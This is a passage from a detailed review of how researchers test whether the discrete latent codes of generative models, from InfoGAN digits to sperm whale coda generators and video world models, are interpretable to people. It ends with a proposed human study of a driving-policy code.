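The results are more encouraging for discrete codes in general. Adding a code for the digit to the β-TCVAE lowered the average difficulty from 5.00 to 3.40 (p = 0.008) and the error score from 16.0 to 6.3 (p = 0.01), although neither difference meets the strict standard. People evidently find a discrete code useful if it stands for something familiar. This code stood for the digit because the model was trained with human labels.

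### What the scores leave out

InfoGAN's scores depend on all its controls together, so a participant who found the correct digit every time but couldn't match its slant would count as a failure. Ross and colleagues don't report how often participants chose the right value of the discrete code. They tested InfoGAN with five dimensions, at least one of them discrete, but don't report the number of discrete values or whether the starting image and the target shared a noise input. If the noise inputs differed, an exact match may have been impossible. The project's code repository, *interactive reconstruction*, contains the trained models, so other researchers could check these details. Ross and colleagues also recorded nearly every move and could use those records to calculate a separate score for the discrete code.

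Ross and colleagues noticed that several participants working with InfoGAN or the model with digit labels never used the discrete code because they hadn't realised they could click its buttons, which hadn't appeared in the practice questions. If InfoGAN's code had ten equally likely values, the target's value would have differed from the starting image's nine times out of ten, and these people would have been trying to turn one digit into another using only the sliders. Their failures reflect the screen design and have little to do with the code's meaning.

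Partly for this reason, Ross and colleagues excluded everyone who solved none of the seven questions, which left 105 of 156 participants across seven models. This rule raises the scores of the hardest models most. In versions with ten continuous dimensions, 42% of the autoencoder's participants qualified, compared with 88% for the model with digit labels. Counting the excluded people as solving nothing lowers the share of questions solved from 0.35 to about 0.15 for the autoencoder and from 0.71 to about 0.62 for the model with digit labels. The paper doesn't give the number excluded for InfoGAN.

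The agreement measure is very sensitive to position. If two digits have 100 white pixels each, they must share at least 86 to reach 75%. Moving a thin vertical stroke sideways by its own width would reduce the agreement to zero, though both images would still look like a 1. In a separate study with ten students, eight said the percentage didn't match their own sense of similarity. This mismatch matters especially for a discrete code that selects the digit, because two sevens in different handwriting may share few pixels.

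People can also solve the questions without understanding the model. Some students moved one slider at a time and watched for the agreement to rise. One found this so easy that they felt able to "hold a conversation" at the same time. This strategy works better for a model with a small range of images, because there are fewer wrong images to try. Ross and colleagues point out that the model with digit labels could reproduce a wider range of digits than the plain β-TCVAE and still did better, so range alone can't explain the results. They had no comparable measure of range for InfoGAN. InfoGAN's questions also came from random draws of its codes, while the other models' questions came from real digits.

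The students' comments are better evidence that the task can measure understanding. When they understood the controls, they knew which one to move and in which direction. The crowdworkers' performance also improved most consistently over the session when they used the models that Ross and colleagues had expected to be interpretable.

*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later used image matching with larger generators. Participants recreated images with two systems for exploring a generator's inputs, and the paper reports that its own system improved their control and understanding. That system's controls are continuous directions, however, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can interpret a discrete code.

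### Do people choose the same labels?

The ten students also labelled the controls as they worked. Each of them tried the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the model with digit labels, half with five continuous dimensions and half with ten. InfoGAN was not part of this study, so there are no labels for its codes. These are some of the labels from the five students who had five dimensions:

| Control | Labels |
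|---|---|
| Digit labels model, discrete code | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| Digit labels model, continuous code 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and one similar label |
| Digit labels model, continuous code 3 | "curve", "TB Skew", "up down bias", "focus up/dwn" |
| β-TCVAE, continuous code 4 | "add bottom left", "3-5-6", "3-5-blob" |
| Autoencoder, continuous code 1 | "791" |

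Four of the five people labelled the discrete code, and all four meant the digit. They also agreed that the second continuous code rotated or slanted it ("ccw" is short for counterclockwise). Agreement was weaker for most of the other controls. Ross and colleagues judged by eye which labels matched and didn't measure agreement, but the contrast with the autoencoder is clear, since most of its controls got one label or none.

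The agreement about the discrete code is unsurprising because the code came from human labels. The β-TCVAE learned without labels, and several of the students' descriptions of its controls list digits that turn into one another, such as "6-7". A description like that reports the changes the students saw, but it doesn't name a property that someone could use to predict how the control would change a 2.

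One student felt they understood what certain controls of the β-TCVAE did but struggled to describe them, because "there's not an agreed upon word for it". So a person may learn to use a code without being able to label it, and a study that only collects labels would miss this. A label can also come easily but not help anyone use the code.

Adding controls made the models harder to understand. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated their understanding of the model with digit labels at 3.6 when it had five continuous dimensions and 2.4 when it had ten. Several of the ten dimensions had almost no visible effect, and students labelled them "nothing" or "ignore".

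### Why guessing from example images failed

Papers usually present codes as a grid of example images, and readers judge from the grid whether the codes make sense. Ross and colleagues also tested a version of this with the shapes and the curves. In their single-dimension task, participants saw an image and guessed whether one hidden code was low, medium or high. On the same screen, some could consult groups of examples for each level, and others could consult rows in which the code increased step by step while the other codes stayed fixed.

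This task did not show that the familiar codes, which stood for slope, height and so on, were easier to understand than the autoencoder's. When participants saw groups of example curves, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and only 65% for the familiar codes. Asked to rate whether the code made sense on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave both models an average of 3.73.

Comments from students who tried the task explain much of this. They compared the image with the examples of high and low values and picked the group that looked most similar, without working out what the code did. The autoencoder's examples within each group sometimes looked so alike that this was easy. Some of the familiar codes, by contrast, were almost impossible to guess. A shape rotated by nearly 360 degrees looks the same as one hardly rotated at all, so the lowest and highest values of the rotation code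 produce the same images. Changing a wave's frequency also has little visible effect if its amplitude is close to zero.

The layout of the examples also mattered. Participants struggled when a shape's horizontal position increased from left to right across a row of images, perhaps because they couldn't separate the shape's movement from the order of the images. They had almost no trouble with vertical position.

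Another problem is that participants guessed the code from an image, as InfoGAN's recognition network does, while someone using a generator needs to predict the image from a code. A person could recognise the high setting of a code by some incidental detail without knowing what raising it would do to a new image. Interactive reconstruction comes closer to testing this, but it doesn't require participants to predict the image either, because they see the result of each change immediately and can undo it.

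*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict how changing a photograph would affect individual units inside an image classifier. Participants compared two ways of covering part of the photograph with a square and chose the one they thought would change the unit's activity more. Without any other images to look at, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images designed to strongly activate the unit raised this to 68%, while simpler alternatives, including ordinary photographs that activated it, raised it to 66% to 67%. Example images can therefore help people predict the effect of an intervention, but they helped only a little here. Predicting the effect of a latent code may be easier, since a person can change the code directly.

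### Codes inside a language model

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, asked people to make a prediction from a discrete code. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained an add-on that takes a word's list from one layer, finds the closest entry in a learned codebook and uses that entry to help reconstruct the list at a higher layer. The entry's number is the code. People can't set this code as an input, unlike InfoGAN's codes, because the language model never receives it.

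In one study, researchers chose 19 sentences from film reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative, about half of them wrongly. In each sentence, they found the word that had contributed most to the classification, looked up its code, and made a word cloud from the other words with that code. Fourteen people saw only the word clouds and guessed how the model had classified each sentence. The researchers repeated the test with word clouds from an older method that groups words by clustering.

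| Source of the word clouds | Correct guesses | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Average confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 78.2% | 0.864 | 8.4 |
| Clustering | 54.1% | 0.59 | 6.0 |

Fleiss' kappa is 1 if everyone always gives the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Participants guessed the model's classification correctly from the codebook's words fairly often. The sample included many of the model's mistakes, so they weren't just recognising good and bad reviews.

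People made 266 guesses for each method, but nearly everyone gave the same answer for a given sentence (kappa = 0.864), so the effective sample size is closer to 19 than to 266. The percentages correspond to about 15 sentences out of 19 for the codebook and 10 for clustering. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.17. The codebook's result is probably better than chance, but its advantage over clustering could be due to the choice of sentences.

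In the clustering test, participants agreed with each other moderately well but were right little more often than if they had flipped a coin. Several people may read the same meaning into a word cloud or a row of images even if the model does something else. Agreement on a label is therefore evidence that the examples suggest the same idea to most people, but the label's accuracy has to be tested separately.

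Participants also only had to choose between positive and negative, so a code whose words were mostly complimentary would do well even if nobody could say what else the words had in common. Participants weren't asked to name a code. The study compared two discrete methods, so it can't show whether people find discrete codes easier to interpret than continuous ones. And because participants only guessed classifications the model had already made, the results don't show whether they could predict what it would do if someone changed the code.

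## What causal tests of codes have found

Researchers can find out what changing a code does without recruiting participants. They intervene on the code by running the generator with each code value and the same noise input, then compare the outputs. Such interventions are much harder with people. A doctor who gives a patient a drug can't observe how the same patient would have fared without it, so medical researchers have to compare groups of patients.

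Testing a driving policy takes more care because the program has to restart the simulator from the same scene and reuse the random numbers used to choose the policy's actions. Nobody can repeat a run this way on a real road.

### Average effect and consistency

Let y be a property that a program can measure in the output, such as the thickness of a stroke. The average effect on y of changing the code from value i to value j is

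E[y(G(z, j)) − y(G(z, i))]

where the average runs over noise inputs z, and the program uses each z with both code values. The consistency of the change is the share of noise inputs for which the expected change occurs. If people expect y to rise by at least m, it is

P[y(G(z, j)) − y(G(z, i)) ≥ m]

A large average effect can hide many exceptions. Suppose engineers switch a driving code from "right" to "left" in 100 pairs of runs, measure how far the car's position shifts to the left, and count any shift of at least one metre as a success. These three imaginary policies have the same average effect:

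| Policy | Result of the switch in 100 pairs of runs | Average effect | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 m to the left in all 100 | 3 m | 100% |
| B | 5 m to the left in 60, no change in 40 | 3 m | 60% |
| C | 5 m to the left in 80, 5 m to the right in 20 | 3 m | 80% |

Consistency matters more than the average to someone who relies on the label "left", because they get a single run. The size of the exceptions matters too. Policy C is more consistent than policy B, but it sends the car the wrong way in a fifth of the runs.

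A thorough test also measures properties that the code should not change. For coloured squares and circles, a test that measured only shape would give the mixed code u a perfect score, even though u also changes the colour.

### A generator for whale clicks

People know in advance which properties to look for in digits or overtaking cars. In *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) tried the method on sperm whale codas, where nobody knows the right answer. Codas are series of clicks, lasting less than two seconds, that the whales exchange. Biologists classify them by the number and rhythm of their clicks, but know little about what individual codas mean. Beguš and colleagues reasoned that a generator with room for only a few codes would use them for the properties that matter most for producing convincing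 codas. Those properties might also carry meaning for whales.

They trained a version of InfoGAN for sound on 2,209 recordings from the waters off Dominica, covering the five most common of about 22 coda types. The generator takes 95 noise inputs and a five-bit code, with each bit set to 0 or 1 during training. Five bits allow 32 combinations, many more than the five coda types, so a single bit could represent a property that several types share.

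After training, Beguš and colleagues drew 2,500 noise vectors. For each one, they raised one bit at a time from −1 to 12.5 while keeping the other four at 0, and a program counted the clicks in every output. The table gives the average change in the number of clicks per unit increase in a bit.

| Range of the bit | Bit 0 | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 12.5 | −0.028 | 0.096 | −0.039 | −0.007 | −0.046 |
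| 1 to 12.5 | −0.082 | 0.079 | −0.087 | −0.038 | −0.083 |

Only bit 1 increased the number of clicks, and Beguš and colleagues conclude that it mainly encodes click number. Raising it also brought the clicks closer together and made their spacing more regular. Real codas with many clicks tend to have both features, but none of the coda types in the training data has more than five clicks. Beguš and colleagues take this match as a sign that the generator learned a rule of whale communication that also holds for codas absent from its training data.

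Beguš and colleagues tested two acoustic properties in the same way. Bit 0 raised the average frequency of the clicks, and bit 3 made the frequency vary more from click to click within a coda. Bits 2 and 4 had no distinctive effect on anything they measured. Those two bits may control a property that nobody thought to measure. The researchers list having to propose which properties to test among the method's main limitations.

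### Codes far outside the trained range

The study's weak point is that bit 1 stands out only at code values above 1. Beguš and colleagues report that between −1 and 1, which they treat as the range seen in training, the bits are highly entangled, meaning that several of them affect the same property.

The published averages give an idea of how entangled the bits are. If the tested values were evenly spaced, multiplying each average by the width of its range gives the total change in the number of clicks. Subtracting one total from the other then gives the change between −1 and 1:

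| Range of the bit | Bit 0 | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | +0.57 | +0.39 | +0.47 | +0.34 | +0.33 |
| 1 to 12.5 | −0.94 | +0.91 | −1.00 | −0.44 | −0.95 |

Raising any of the five bits from −1 to 1 increased the number of clicks, and bits 0 and 2 had a larger effect than bit 1. Part of this shared increase may have occurred because the generator often produced noise instead of clicks at −1. But someone using the generator with ordinary code values would have no reason to pick bit 1 as the control for the number of clicks.

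Each bit takes only the values 0 and 1 in training, so even −1 to 1 overstates the training range. The number of clicks also hardly varies in the training data. Four of the five coda types have five clicks, and the other has four.

Beguš and colleagues reply that training only loosely enforces the link between code and output. They think each bit has one primary effect and some weaker secondary ones, and that the primary effect dominates at extreme values. As evidence, they note that as bits 0, 2 and 4 increase beyond 1, the number of clicks falls and then levels off, while for bit 1 it keeps rising.

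This interpretation is plausible, but the test may instead show what the network does when one input far outweighs the rest. The noise inputs stay between −1 and 1, so a bit set to 12.5 can dominate the weighted sums in the generator's first layer. This never happened in training, so the discriminator never scored output produced this way. Chen and colleagues also pushed their continuous codes beyond the training range, but only from 1 to 2, and those codes had taken many values in training.

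The outputs also became noisier at high values. When the click-counting program found several possible sets of clicks, it chose the most evenly spaced one, which could make a noisy output seem more regular than it was. This probably doesn't explain the results for bit 1, since the same program processed the outputs for every bit and the other bits didn't show the same pattern.

Beguš and colleagues ran several checks:

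- They trained a second model with six bits. One bit again came to control the number of clicks, though a second bit had some effect too.
- They repeated the click count with newly drawn noise and got almost identical curves.
- They trained a separate model to predict the number of clicks from all 100 inputs. It relied most on bit 1. However, bit 1 varied over 13.5 units in these data and each noise input over only two, so bit 1 had a large advantage.

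The second model is the most informative check, because a new training run could easily have turned out differently. But all three checks use the same extreme values, so none shows that the effect at 12.5 is a clearer version of the code's effect at ordinary values.

The study reports average effects but not how much they vary between codas. Over the full range, bit 1 added about 1.3 clicks on average, which could mean one or two more clicks in nearly every coda or many more in a few. Beguš and colleagues acknowledge that a bit's effect may depend on the noise, and say they were mainly interested in whether an effect exists. They have published their intermediate data, so others may be able to calculate the variation.

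### The same method on human speech

The case for extreme values rests partly on earlier work with English words, where anyone can check the answer. *CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (Beguš, 2020) introduced two versions of InfoGAN for speech. CiwGAN has a one-hot code with one value per word. FiwGAN, the version later used for whales, has a binary code, so three bits can represent eight words.

Beguš trained ciwGAN on 3,205 recordings of five words, then set the active position in the code to 2 instead of the usual 1 and generated 100 sounds for each code value, using the same 100 noise vectors every time. A trained phonetician who was not an author and did not know the details of the experiment transcribed the sounds. The percentages are the share of noise vectors for which a code value produced the expected word, so they measure consistency.

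| Expected word | Produced | Most common other word |
|---|---|---|
| rag | 98% | – |
| water | 84% | oily (10%) |
| suit | 72% | year (21%) |
| year | 70% | suit (12%) |
| oily | 26% | water (61%) |

The code clearly affects which word the generator produces, but its reliability varies widely. The label "oily" is wrong most of the time. Beguš chose it because "water" already had a better code and this code value produced "oily" more often than any other value. With further training, the label's consistency rose to 37%. Beguš also assigned the labels after examining the same outputs used to calculate the percentages, so a fair test would need new noise vectors.

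Results also depended on the vocabulary. In a model trained on ten words, nine had consistencies between 39% and 99%. No code value produced the tenth word, "rag", more than about 20% of the time, although it was the most reliable word in the smaller model.

FiwGAN did less well, as one would expect from a shorter code. With eight words and three bits, six words had a consistency between 46% and 61%, while "water" and "like" competed for the same code. One bit seemed to control the sound "s", which is the closest parallel to the whale study, since that study labels single bits. The codes for "ask", "greasy" and "suit" all had the first bit on. Beguš notes that this could be a coincidence. If the eight codes were assigned at random, one to each word, any given three words would share the value of at least one bit 43% of the time.

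These percentages are all for codes set to 2. Beguš argues that much larger values make the output almost always the same typical word, which reveals what the code stands for. This supports using extreme values with whales, although nobody can identify a coda the way a listener can confirm that a sound is the word "suit".

The speech research also weakens one step in the argument about whales. In an earlier study, Beguš used a generator with no recognition network and no information term, and found noise inputs that forced an "s" into the output when set beyond their training range. So ordinary noise inputs can control recognisable properties too. Finding that a bit controls the number of clicks therefore doesn't show that the generator uses its limited code for the most important properties.

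### What the codes led researchers to find

The strongest support for the whale study comes from real recordings. Researchers had not previously considered the frequency content of codas significant. Beguš and colleagues report that they followed up the effects of bits 0 and 3 and found two patterns. The clicks of some codas have one peak in their frequency spectrum and those of others have two, a difference the team compares to the one between human vowels. In some codas, a peak also rises or falls from click to click, as in a diphthong. Both patterns occur independently of the traditional coda types.

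This evidence about whales doesn't depend on code values of 12.5. It shows that opaque generators can help researchers find properties worth investigating, even if the reasoning that led to them is uncertain. But it doesn't establish that whales use these differences to communicate. Researchers could investigate that by playing codas that differ only in frequency and observing whether whales respond differently.

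### Moving a code from one video to another

A label is useful only if the code has the same effect outside the situation where someone chose the label. Several studies in 2026 tested this with latent actions, which a network infers from two video frames, as in ELA. In these studies, a second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. In a transfer test, researchers infer a code from one video and apply it to another. For example, a code inferred from a deer's jump has kept its effect if it makes a bear jump.

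In *Olaf-World*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain why this may fail. Training compares the predicted and real frames within each clip but never compares codes across clips, so the same movement can have different codes in different scenes. They trained a classifier to recognise eight actions from the codes of first-person videos, then tested it on codes from third-person videos. With AdaWorld, an existing method, the classifier's score fell from 0.60 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. With their own method, which ties codes to their visible effects, it fell from 0.81 to 0.63.

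These codes are continuous, as are most of those in the transfer tests. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) compared continuous and discrete codes in a round-trip test. They inferred codes from one video, applied them to a second, inferred codes again from the result, and applied the new codes to the first video. The error in the predicted frames rose by 3% to 7% with discrete codes and by 13% to 34% with continuous ones.

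The discrete codes seem to transfer better, but they also had less effect on the predictions. On ordinary internet videos, the model with discrete codes predicted little better than one with no code, and a code with hardly any effect can't raise the error much when it is moved to another video. The most expressive continuous codes still had a lower error after the round trip than the discrete codes had before it.

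Garrido and colleagues also applied the movement of a man walking left to a flying ball, which then moved left. In another example, they applied a walking action to a scene with two people, and only the person nearest to the original walker's position in the picture moved. "Something here moves left" would therefore be a better label for that code than "a person walks".

*SurgTransfer* (2026) compares discrete and continuous codes on surgical videos. The discrete version has a round-trip error of 0.327, compared with 0.297 for the full continuous system, but the full system also models several steps together. A continuous version that works step by step, like the discrete one, has an error of 0.322, so discreteness itself made almost no difference to this measure. It did make the generated videos much less realistic.

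### Scores that a useless code cannot win

Amarnath R (2026), in *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models*, shows that a common transfer score can be perfect for a model that ignores its code. The score compares the error after transfer with the error from simply repeating the earlier frame:

G = (E_copy − E_transfer) / (E_copy − E_own)

E_own is the error when the target video's own code is used. If the model ignores the code, E_transfer equals E_own and G is 1. Amarnath R instead compares the right action with wrong ones from the same source, such as a deer's jump with its walk and its fall:

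S = (E_wrong − E_transfer) / (E_wrong − E_own)

If the errors are 0.010 with the target's own code, 0.014 with the right transferred action, 0.020 with wrong ones and 0.030 for repeating the frame (E_copy), then G is 0.8 and S is 0.6. If a model ignores its code, all the errors except E_copy are equal, so S is undefined.

Amarnath R tested five small models on animated characters. S was between 0.98 and 1.00 when the characters had the same body and differed only in clothes, hair and skin. Transfer between animals was much harder to judge. With a fixed camera, most models did no better than a simple program that scored 0.71 by sliding the target character across the screen as far as the source had moved, without changing its pose. When the camera followed the character, sliding no longer helped, and the best model scored 0.46 for a family of animals it had not seen in training and 0.20 for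 humans.

The codes still contained information about the action. A simple classifier given the codes of unseen animals could tell which of six actions they were performing with 66% to 86% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. A network can therefore recover "jump" from a code that is much less effective at making another character jump. InfoGAN's bound on mutual information measures only this kind of recovery, not the code's effect on another character.

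Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, measured the effect of a code and its dependence on context separately. To measure the effect, they compared predictions made with the right code and with a random one. For context dependence, they collected groups of eight video transitions with the same true action and applied each code to the other seven scenes. If M_own is the error in the code's own scene and M_other the error in another, the score is

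D = (M_other − M_own) / (M_other + M_own)

The score is 0 if the code works equally well in both scenes and approaches 1 if it works only in its own scene. A score of 0.5 means the error is three times as large in the other scene. The table gives results for four video games. LAPO is an earlier method with discrete codes, and CLAW is Ayalew and colleagues' continuous method.

| Game | LAPO: effect (decibels) | LAPO: context dependence | CLAW: effect (decibels) | CLAW: context dependence |
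|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 9.1 | 0.42 | 8.3 | 0.28 |
| Climber | 4.9 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.51 |
| Jumper | 5.9 | 0.50 | 9.1 | 0.48 |
| Ninja | 5.3 | 0.35 | 9.0 | 0.17 |

LAPO's codes had a large effect, unlike the discrete codes in Garrido and colleagues' study, but the effect depended heavily on the scene. The two methods differ in much more than discreteness, so the comparison can't show that continuous codes transfer better in general. It does show why both effect size and context dependence need to be measured. In Crafter, AdaWorld's context dependence was only 0.01, which is nearly perfect, but its codes had almost no effect (0.15 decibels).

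These scores measure prediction errors, not how often the intended action occurs, so none of them is a consistency as defined above. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped the codes of three pairs of videos of people using their hands. In the published pictures, the movement changes while the scene stays the same, but three chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

### Interventions as a measure of disentanglement

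Researchers have also used interventions to score how well a model separates properties. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, intervene on the images instead of the codes. Suppose a code is meant to represent shape. They keep the shape fixed, change the other known factors, such as size and position, and record how far the inferred code moves. Their score is roughly

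1 − (largest shift with the shape fixed) / (largest shift when any factor may change)

A score of 1 means that nothing except shape affects the code. The score uses the largest shift rather than the average, so even a rare combination of factors that disturbs the code lowers the score. But to compute it, researchers need to know the true factors and be able to change them one at a time, which is usually possible only with synthetic images. Like InfoGAN's 5% error rate, the score covers only the step from image to code.

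In *Counterfactuals Uncover the Modular Structure of Deep Generative Models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) intervene inside the generator. They copy the values of a group of internal units from the generation of one image into that of another and record which pixels change. Repeating this for many pairs shows which part of the picture the group influences. The method doesn't require a list of true factors. In generators of faces, it identified groups of units that mainly affected areas such as the hair or the background, but a person still had to recognise and name those areas.

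Every causal test depends on what someone chooses to measure. In the hypothetical digit generator whose code selects the stroke thickness, changing the code from its fourth value to its fifth has a consistency of 100% if a program measures thickness, but no effect if the program checks which digit appears. The intervention shows that the code controls thickness, but not whether people have separate concepts for the fourth and fifth of ten thicknesses.

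## A study that would show whether a code has meaning for people

People have tried to match images using InfoGAN's controls, and programs have switched codes and measured the results. Neither test can show that one person's label for a code lets another person predict what the generator will do. A study of a driving code with two values, like the one Li and colleagues trained on overtaking, could test this directly. Other researchers might choose different thresholds and numbers of participants from those proposed here.

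A driving code suits such a study because it has only two values to label, most people have seen cars overtake, and the simulator can produce any number of clips. A program can also replay a scene with either code value while keeping the random numbers the same.

The study needs four groups of participants:

| Group | What they receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Clips grouped by code value | Write a label for each value, sort new clips, predict the car's path |
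| Readers | One writer's labels and no example clips | Predict the car's path |
| Viewers | Clips grouped by code value, then pairs of new clips | Match each clip to a value and describe other differences |
| Inspectors | Clips from two policies, one of them faulty | Pick the faulty policy |

### Writing labels

Each writer watches ten clips for each code value, under the neutral headings A and B, and writes a label for each heading. Both sets of clips start from the same ten scenes, so the labels can't reflect a difference between the scenes. In their test with word lists, Prouteau and colleagues similarly chose intruders that were about as common as the topic's own words, so that annotators couldn't use frequency as a clue.

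The writers then sort 20 new clips into A and B. This step comes from *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025), in which crowdworkers read seven documents from a topic, wrote a label for it, and rated how well seven more documents fitted the label. *ProxAnn* also included an Amazon review of kitchen sponges to catch people who weren't paying attention. A clip of a parked car could serve as the same check here.

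Writers who can't find words for a label may leave it blank and continue sorting. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) question the assumption that anything interpretable must have a meaning people can state briefly. They consider it enough that people can tell examples from non-examples. The sorting task measures this ability separately from the labels.

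### Predicting from a label

A reader receives one writer's labels and then watches a few seconds of driving. The screen shows the code value the program is about to set, and the reader draws their prediction of the car's path on a map of the road.

The opening seconds come from a recording of a human driver, and then the policy takes over. If the policy drove the opening with the code already set, the car might start drifting to the left, and readers could predict that it would keep drifting without using the label.

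The program then runs the policy twice from the same point with the same random numbers, once with each code value. An answer is correct if the drawing is closer to the path for the displayed value than to the path for the other value. If the two paths are practically identical, the program marks the answer right or wrong at random. Because the program also picks the displayed value at random, someone who ignores it will be right half the time, however good they are at reading traffic. As a check, 13 more readers get the headings A and B without labels. If they score well above 50%, the design has a flaw.

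Drawing also avoids the need for buttons marked "left" and "right", which would give away what the code might mean. Readers could still guess from the map that the answer involves position. Testing a code for speed would need another format, such as asking readers to mark where the car will be after three seconds.

Suppose that a label is correct in a share q of scenes, that the code has no effect in the rest, and that every reader understands the label. Their accuracy will then be

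q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

An accuracy of 65% could therefore come from a code that works in only 30% of scenes, and 80% from one that works in 60%. A score clearly above 50% shows that the label has some value, but only a much higher score shows that people can rely on it.

The writers also make 20 predictions. If they predict well and the readers don't, people can learn the code from clips, but their labels don't pass on what they learned.

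### Switching the code

Viewers first watch the same kind of grouped clips as the writers, then see new clips in pairs. In half the pairs, the program switches the code but keeps the starting state and the random numbers. In the other half, it keeps the code and changes the random numbers. Viewers don't know which kind of pair they are seeing. They assign each clip to A or B, then describe anything else that differs.

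Mistakes on the first kind of pair suggest that the switch often has no visible effect, while mistakes on the second kind suggest that chance can override the code. Viewers' descriptions can reveal side effects. For example, if many viewers notice that the car also brakes later under B, "passes on the left" is an incomplete label.

### What to compare the code with

Researchers would train five copies of InfoGAIL from different random seeds and test all five. Each copy would need its own writers because the numbering of the values can change between training runs.

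They would also train two policies with supplied codes instead of learned ones. For the first, K-means sorts the demonstrations into two clusters, and the cluster number becomes the code. K-means should cluster whole demonstrations here, because it barely beat chance on individual frames in Li and colleagues' comparison. If readers do equally well with the K-means code, InfoGAIL's code may still be meaningful, but its training method wasn't needed to find the distinction. For the second policy, a person labels each demonstration with the side on which the driver passed. The readers' score with this code estimates the best result the test allows.

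The last control is a random split, in which the program shuffles InfoGAIL's clips into two groups without regard to the code and 13 writers label them. People who see two groups will probably assume they differ, and this control measures how often they report a difference that isn't there. If these writers are as confident as the others, confidence is not evidence of meaning. Agreement can mislead in the same way, as it did for the clustering method in the word-cloud study by Garg, Yu and colleagues.

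### From prediction to use

Participants who draw paths have to think about the label because they have little else to go on, but someone supervising a car might ignore it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from prediction tasks carry over to decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It explained its judgement by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

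In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, participants judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and its explanations.

| Share of correct answers | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the meal, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task did not reveal the most important difference, which was how often people resisted bad advice. People's opinions were no more reliable. Of those who predicted the AI's answers, 58% trusted the version with similar meals more, while 65% of those who judged the meals trusted the list of ingredients more, although it left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

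They also asked eleven people to think aloud while judging meals, and their preferences resembled those from the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. The proposed study therefore wouldn't ask participants to think aloud or count ratings of how clear a label seems as evidence that the label works.

Ross and colleagues reply that a decision task in a research setting is itself a proxy for real use, so such comparisons only test whether one proxy predicts another. They add that success at a practical task may not reflect understanding. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to measure prediction and use separately.

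The inspectors' task measures whether people can use the code's labels. It is modeled on *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, a 2021 study in which people without expertise in AI had to say which of two programs playing Space Invaders was flawed, with and without explanations. Here, each inspector compares ten pairs of driving policies, and one policy in each pair has a planted fault. In five pairs the fault involves the code, such as ignoring it when another car is close behind. The other five have unrelated faults, such as braking too late. All inspectors can see the code value, but only half of them see its label, and nobody tells them to use it. Labels should help with the first kind of fault because they describe what the car is supposed to do, but they could distract people from the second kind.

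Researchers can also run such tests in real cars. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) studied a system that explains a car's behaviour in terms of concepts. MIT News gives the example of a car that announces "approaching pedestrians". That concept already has an ordinary name, whereas a latent code has none until someone labels it.

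### Criteria for success and failure

Researchers should publish their criteria before recruiting anyone. Otherwise, almost any result above 50% could pass for proof that the code is interpretable. These are possible thresholds:

| Claim | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The code controls something people can see | Viewers match both clips correctly in at least 90% of pairs of each kind | Under 70% for either kind |
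| People share a label for it | Writers' agreement in sorting is at least 0.7, and readers predict at least 80% of paths correctly | Readers are right less than 65% of the time |
| The meaning is stable | Readers' accuracy falls by less than 10 points on new tracks, and at least four of the five copies meet the first two criteria | A fall of 20 points or more, or at most two copies succeed |
| The label is useful | Inspectors with labels find significantly more of the faults that involve the code, and no fewer of the others | Labels make no difference, or people miss more of the other faults |

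Results between the two thresholds would leave a claim undecided. A code could also pass some tests and fail others. For example, viewers might see its effect clearly on every track while writers fail to agree on a name for it.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Hoyle and colleagues used groups of documents based on human labels, the average alpha for ratings of fit was 0.80. For topics that models had learned, the averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.71. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore hard but possible to reach.

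The 80% threshold for readers allows for some misunderstanding. If the code works in 90% of scenes and has no effect in the rest, readers who understand the label will be right 95% of the time. If only two-thirds of readers understand it and the others guess, average accuracy is 80%. Engineers who wanted passengers to rely on the label would need a higher threshold.

Five copies are too few to estimate how often training succeeds. If only half of training runs produced a good code, at least four of the five copies would still succeed 19% of the time. Once people have agreed that the code stands for which side the car passes on, a program can check that side in many more copies.

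### How many people and how many clips

The smallest effect worth detecting might be an accuracy of 65% where guessing gives 50%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (two-sided) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of independent judgments they need is then

n = [1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.65 × 0.35)]² / (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 85

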